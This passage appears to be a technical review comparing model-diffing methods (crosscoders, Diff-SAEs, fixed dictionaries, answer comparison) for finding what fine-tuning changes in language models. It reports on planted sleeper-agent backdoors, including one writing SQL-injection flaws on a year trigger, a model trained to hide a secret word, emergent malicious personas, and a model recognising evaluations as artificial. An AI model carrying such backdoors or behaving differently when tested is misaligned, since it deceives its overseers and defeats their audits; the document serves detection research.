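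It is unclear exactly how these features were tested. Both papers print the same results for many of them, but Naghashyar and colleagues describe removing the direction at a single layer and comparing with random features, while Batra and colleagues describe removing it at every layer and testing the same feature on non-spatial questions.

In the follow-up, removing the top ten spatial features of PaliGemma 2, one at a time, lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, against 0.5 for random features. Removing five features for reading text in images lowered it by 16.9 points on average. For each of six categories of unsafe requests, removing the top feature cut the rate of successful attacks by 18 to 28 points. For a minority of the safety features, removal made the model's output collapse instead of producing a refusal, and the researchers had to filter these features out afterwards.

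Batra and colleagues also tested whether looking for rotation helps. When they selected features only by how they fire, removing them lowered scores by 15.1 points on spatial questions but 25.9 on general ones, so the removal damaged the model as a whole. When they required features to respond to visual input and rotate as well, the general damage disappeared, but so did nearly all of the spatial effect. Only the full procedure, which also used neutral prompts, kept the spatial effect without the general damage. The rotation filter plausibly helps avoid that damage because features the model needs for everything keep their directions during fine-tuning, so the filter excludes them.

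Both studies call their approach stage-wise, but they compare dictionaries across a single step, from the original method's Stage S straight to Stage F, which changes the model and the data together. A feature's direction could therefore change because the new data consists of short questions, even if the model learned nothing visual. To separate these causes, researchers could adapt one copy of the dictionary to the original Llama on the same questions without images, and another to LLaVA-MORE on ordinary text, then continue both to the final stage.

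Other checks partly fill the gap. When Batra and colleagues removed the same ten spatial directions from a checkpoint of PaliGemma 2 saved before instruction tuning, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points instead of 12.3. The test questions were the same, so the model's reliance on these directions must have grown. But that checkpoint could already process images, so the comparison covers only the last part of visual training. They also kept the text fixed and replaced the image with a different picture, a gray rectangle or random noise. Features for reading text lost up to 37% of their average activation, while the spatial features lost 7% to 13%, so most of the spatial features' activity did not depend on having the right image.

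## How it compares with other ways of diffing models

Other ways of diffing models need fewer training runs than the stage-wise method, and none of them requires the fine-tuning text. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once, and a Diff-SAE learns a dictionary of the differences between their activations. A simpler approach is to train an ordinary dictionary once, keep it fixed, and measure which features fire more in the fine-tuned model. Researchers can also have a language model compare the two models' answers, without looking at their internals.

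| Method | Works across architectures? | Needs the fine-tuning text? | Dictionaries to train | What counts as a difference |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Stage-wise | No | Yes | One, plus four further runs | A feature's direction turns |
| Crosscoder | Yes | No | One | A feature contributes to only one model |
| Diff-SAE | No | No | One | Any feature of the difference |
| Fixed dictionary | No | No | One, or none if it already exists | A feature fires more or less |
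| Comparing answers | Yes | No | None | A pattern in the answers |

None of these methods can find a feature that never fires on the text the researchers use, so even those that work without the fine-tuning text need some text on which the change appears.

### Crosscoders

For model diffing, a crosscoder takes the activations of models A and B on the same text and computes a single set of feature values f(x) from both. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activation. In the version that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe, training minimizes the average of

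‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

Researchers then compare the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors:

r_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, a value near 1 means only B has it, and a value near 0 means only A has it. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this test to M models by computing each model's share of a feature's total decoder length, so a feature that all of them use equally has a share of 1/M in each.

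The penalty encourages exclusive features because it adds the two lengths. A feature of length 1 in both models incurs twice the penalty of a feature of length 1 in only one. If training instead penalized the length of the two vectors concatenated, the second model would add only 41% to the penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this version produces no exclusive features.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They found between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model, but most were not easy to interpret. A few thousand shared features had decoder vectors with very low or negative cosine similarity between the two models. The researchers suspect these are old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way, which makes them the closest counterpart to the features stage-wise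 diffing selects.

Bricken and colleagues reported that a crosscoder applied to sleeper agents found the relevant features but did not separate them from unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, including Bricken, later proposed an explanation and a remedy. In their crosscoders, features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared features, and many were polysemantic. A shared feature reduces the error in both models for twice the penalty, so it gives twice the net benefit when features compete for too few places in the dictionary. An exclusive feature can compete only by covering several unrelated things. The effect appeared in synthetic data when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

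To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features for shared material. Each of these had the same decoder vector in both models, and its penalty was only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The researchers then compared the "I HATE YOU" agent with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features were readable, and roughly 90% related to the planted behavior, though it is unclear from the wording whether that means 90% of all the exclusive features or only of the readable ones.

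This is the closest thing to a direct comparison with the stage-wise method, for which Claude flagged 12% of the selected features as relevant on the same kind of agent. But the 12% came from an automated check, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not explain how they judged relevance. They also report no baseline that keeps the sleeper data but removes the sleeper agent. A baseline of this kind weakened the stage-wise result.

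Some exclusive features are artifacts of the penalty. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and identified two ways in which a shared concept can look exclusive. One is shrinkage. Suppose that a feature should contribute an amount c to a model's activation, and the crosscoder makes it contribute s. The loss is

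(c − s)² + λs,

which is lowest at s = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is below λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while a contribution of 0.15 in the base model disappears. The feature then seems exclusive to the chat model even though the base model uses it as well.

The other artifact is decoupling, where training splits a concept shared by both models into two exclusive features, one for each model. This can happen because two exclusive features with length 1 that fire on the same tokens incur the same sparsity penalty as one shared feature with length 1 in both models. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features with a cosine similarity of 1. Such splits might partly explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, often with similar meanings.

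Minder and colleagues tested 3,176 supposedly chat-only features by measuring how much of each was present in the base model's activations, and most failed. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and does not penalize decoder length. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed the test.

They also checked whether these features matter for behavior by adding them to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model from there. Near the start of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK features with the most unequal decoder lengths closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, ranking features this way did not pick out the more important half.

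However, Minder and colleagues could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that had started firing on different text. A crosscoder computes one value f_i(x) for both models. If an old feature starts to fire on a trigger in the new model only, that value cannot describe both models, and the crosscoder may represent the change with an exclusive feature. Stage-wise diffing has an advantage here because researchers can look up what the same feature did before fine-tuning, as long as each feature keeps its number.

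Crosscoders are better suited to comparing models with different architectures, because a dictionary trained on one model cannot simply continue training on the other's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model by fixing their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In another comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

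Most of the exclusive features did not capture meaningful differences in behavior, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen. They add that it can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. In early experiments on such pairs, it again produced near-duplicate features for both models.

The label "shared" is also less certain when the models have different architectures. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Many features counted as shared when judged by decoder length, but their directions in the two models had almost no similarity. The paper concludes that the standard crosscoder overestimates what such models share. However, models that start from different random weights have no common axes, so the same concept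 could easily have unrelated directions in the two models.

### Dictionaries of differences

A Diff-SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a different input. Researchers run the same text through both models and train the autoencoder on

Δ(x) = x^B − x^A,

where B is the fine-tuned model. Anything that both models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary has only the changes to describe.

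*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on a small version of the coding sleeper agent. The model, SmolLM2-360M, learned to write database queries with an SQL injection flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The differences between the two models made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. A crosscoder also has to reconstruct the rest.

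Kumar scored each method by its best single feature, using

score = 2PR/(P + R) × (1 − FPR).

P is the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggered samples, R is the share of triggered samples on which the feature activates, and FPR is its false-positive rate. In the main comparison, the Diff-SAE scored 0.40 after both light and full fine-tuning, while the crosscoder scored 0.010 after light fine-tuning and 0.000 after full fine-tuning.

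The Diff-SAE reached the highest score possible on this test, 0.40. The scoring rule counts a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it fires most strongly, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could be counted as active on only a quarter of the samples with the trigger, which gives a score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 crosscoder features scored well below that. The crosscoder may have failed to train. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, and its penalty omitted the decoder lengths that normally encourage exclusive features. It did better at the deepest layer tested after full fine-tuning, where it scored 0.235. Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

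The study is good evidence that a Diff-SAE can isolate this backdoor, but weak evidence that crosscoders cannot. The backdoor was also prominent, appearing in 40% of the fine-tuning examples.

Diff-SAEs are vulnerable to drift because a rotation shared by all activations doesn't cancel when one model's activation is subtracted from the other's. If fine-tuning rotated every activation by 5 degrees, the squared length of the difference would be 4 sin²(2.5°), or about 0.8%, of the activation's squared length. That is roughly the size of the whole difference Kumar measured at some of the middle layers, and the difference caused by rotation would contain traces of every concept in the text. A crosscoder is less vulnerable because each feature has a separate direction in each model.

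Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined the two designs. They kept the crosscoder's reconstruction of both models, reserved 20% of the features for shared material, and added a term that makes the other features predict the difference:

‖Δ(x) − Σ f_i(x) (d_i^B − d_i^A)‖².

Part of the training text consisted of answers that the two models had written themselves, so it contained examples of how their behavior differed.

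The researchers tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with one to nine billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, one had learned to hide a secret word, and others gave harmful advice. One had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the researchers examined the three features with the most unequal decoder lengths. In every model, at least one of the three fired on relevant text and changed the trained behavior when they steered with it, although the effect on the cat preference was weak.

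A crosscoder with the reserved shared features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed succeeded on six of the ten models, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. The researchers also compared their results with those of the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no sparse dictionary and has an AI agent question the model repeatedly. The two methods performed about equally well except on the preference for cats, where the agent did better.

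Kassem and colleagues also ran a control on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. None of the features reserved for differences stood out, and the decoder-length ratios were all between 0.492 and 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder test.

Neither Kumar nor Kassem and colleagues included the stage-wise method in their main comparisons, so their results do not show where it would rank.

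### One fixed dictionary for both models

Researchers can also find differences between models using a fixed dictionary. They run the same prompts through both models, compute each feature's average activation in each model, and rank the features by how much that average rose or fell.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study a surprising effect of fine-tuning. After training on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's original training, then applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, then steered with the top 1,000 to find the ten that most strongly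 controlled the misbehavior.

The strongest of the ten features, called "toxic persona", activates on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. The feature could also give an early warning, because it was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

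The full procedure depends on knowing what behavior to look for. Wang and colleagues also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to bring out misbehavior. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm still appeared in the top 100. An auditor might have noticed them by reading the labels, but the researchers do not know how well anyone could confirm a feature's effect on an unforeseen behavior.

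Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes using the same approach to audit the model before release. Anthropic trained a dictionary on a snapshot from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It checked that the dictionary's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then compared an early snapshot with the final model.

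On prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were among those whose activity increased most between the early model and the final one. The final model apparently represented these tests as artificial more strongly than the early one did. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to awareness that a test is artificial, misbehavior increased in some scenarios, but its measured level was still no worse than that of Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.

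The rankings depended heavily on the prompts. On ordinary chat questions, the features that rose most were mostly about conversation layout, such as the colon after "Human". Even on the misbehavior tests, several of the top ten were about formatting.

These studies found old features that fired more, a change that stage-wise diffing could miss altogether because its scores use only decoder vectors.

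A fixed dictionary has the opposite weakness, because it can make a concept seem weaker when only its direction has changed. Suppose a feature's encoder row points along a concept's old direction and its offset is zero. If fine-tuning rotates the concept by an angle θ, the feature's activation falls to cos θ times its old value, which is 64% for a rotation of 50 degrees. Only a dictionary that adapts to the new model can show the new direction.

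An entirely new direction would appear partly as small changes in unrelated features and partly as reconstruction error. Checking the average error, as Anthropic did, is unlikely to reveal a rare change. If the error doubled on one token in a thousand, the average would rise by only 0.1%.

Keeping the dictionary fixed also prevents the change under study from influencing the features. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) relies on this to examine image generators after an edit meant to remove a concept. The dictionary learns only from the original model, so researchers can copy a feature's value from that model into the edited one and see whether the concept comes back.

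### Comparing answers alone

Training a dictionary may be unnecessary if a language model can describe how two models' answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model then listed the differences between each pair of answers and summarized those that recurred. This worked about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder, and its descriptions were more general. For example, it reported that one model used tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method reported that the model used more vertical bars and hyphens.

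However, the autoencoder method in this comparison also used only the models' answers. It passed them through a separate "reader" model and looked for features that fired more on one model's answers than on the other's. Kempf and colleagues therefore did not test any method that examines the insides of the models being compared.

Comparing models' answers can still reveal a lot. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found that it gave harmful advice. Only the language-model method detected that its answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. In a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected an undocumented increase in tables, from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. Outside testers usually cannot obtain a commercial model's activations, so comparing answers may be their only option.

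Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the prompts made that assumption relevant, and the model rarely expressed it even on those. Rare behavior is hard to find by sampling prompts. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one example.

Some differences may not affect the answers at all. The toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o before the misalignment test detected anything, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the Gemma model's internals could plausibly have exposed its assumption about users, but they did not try this.
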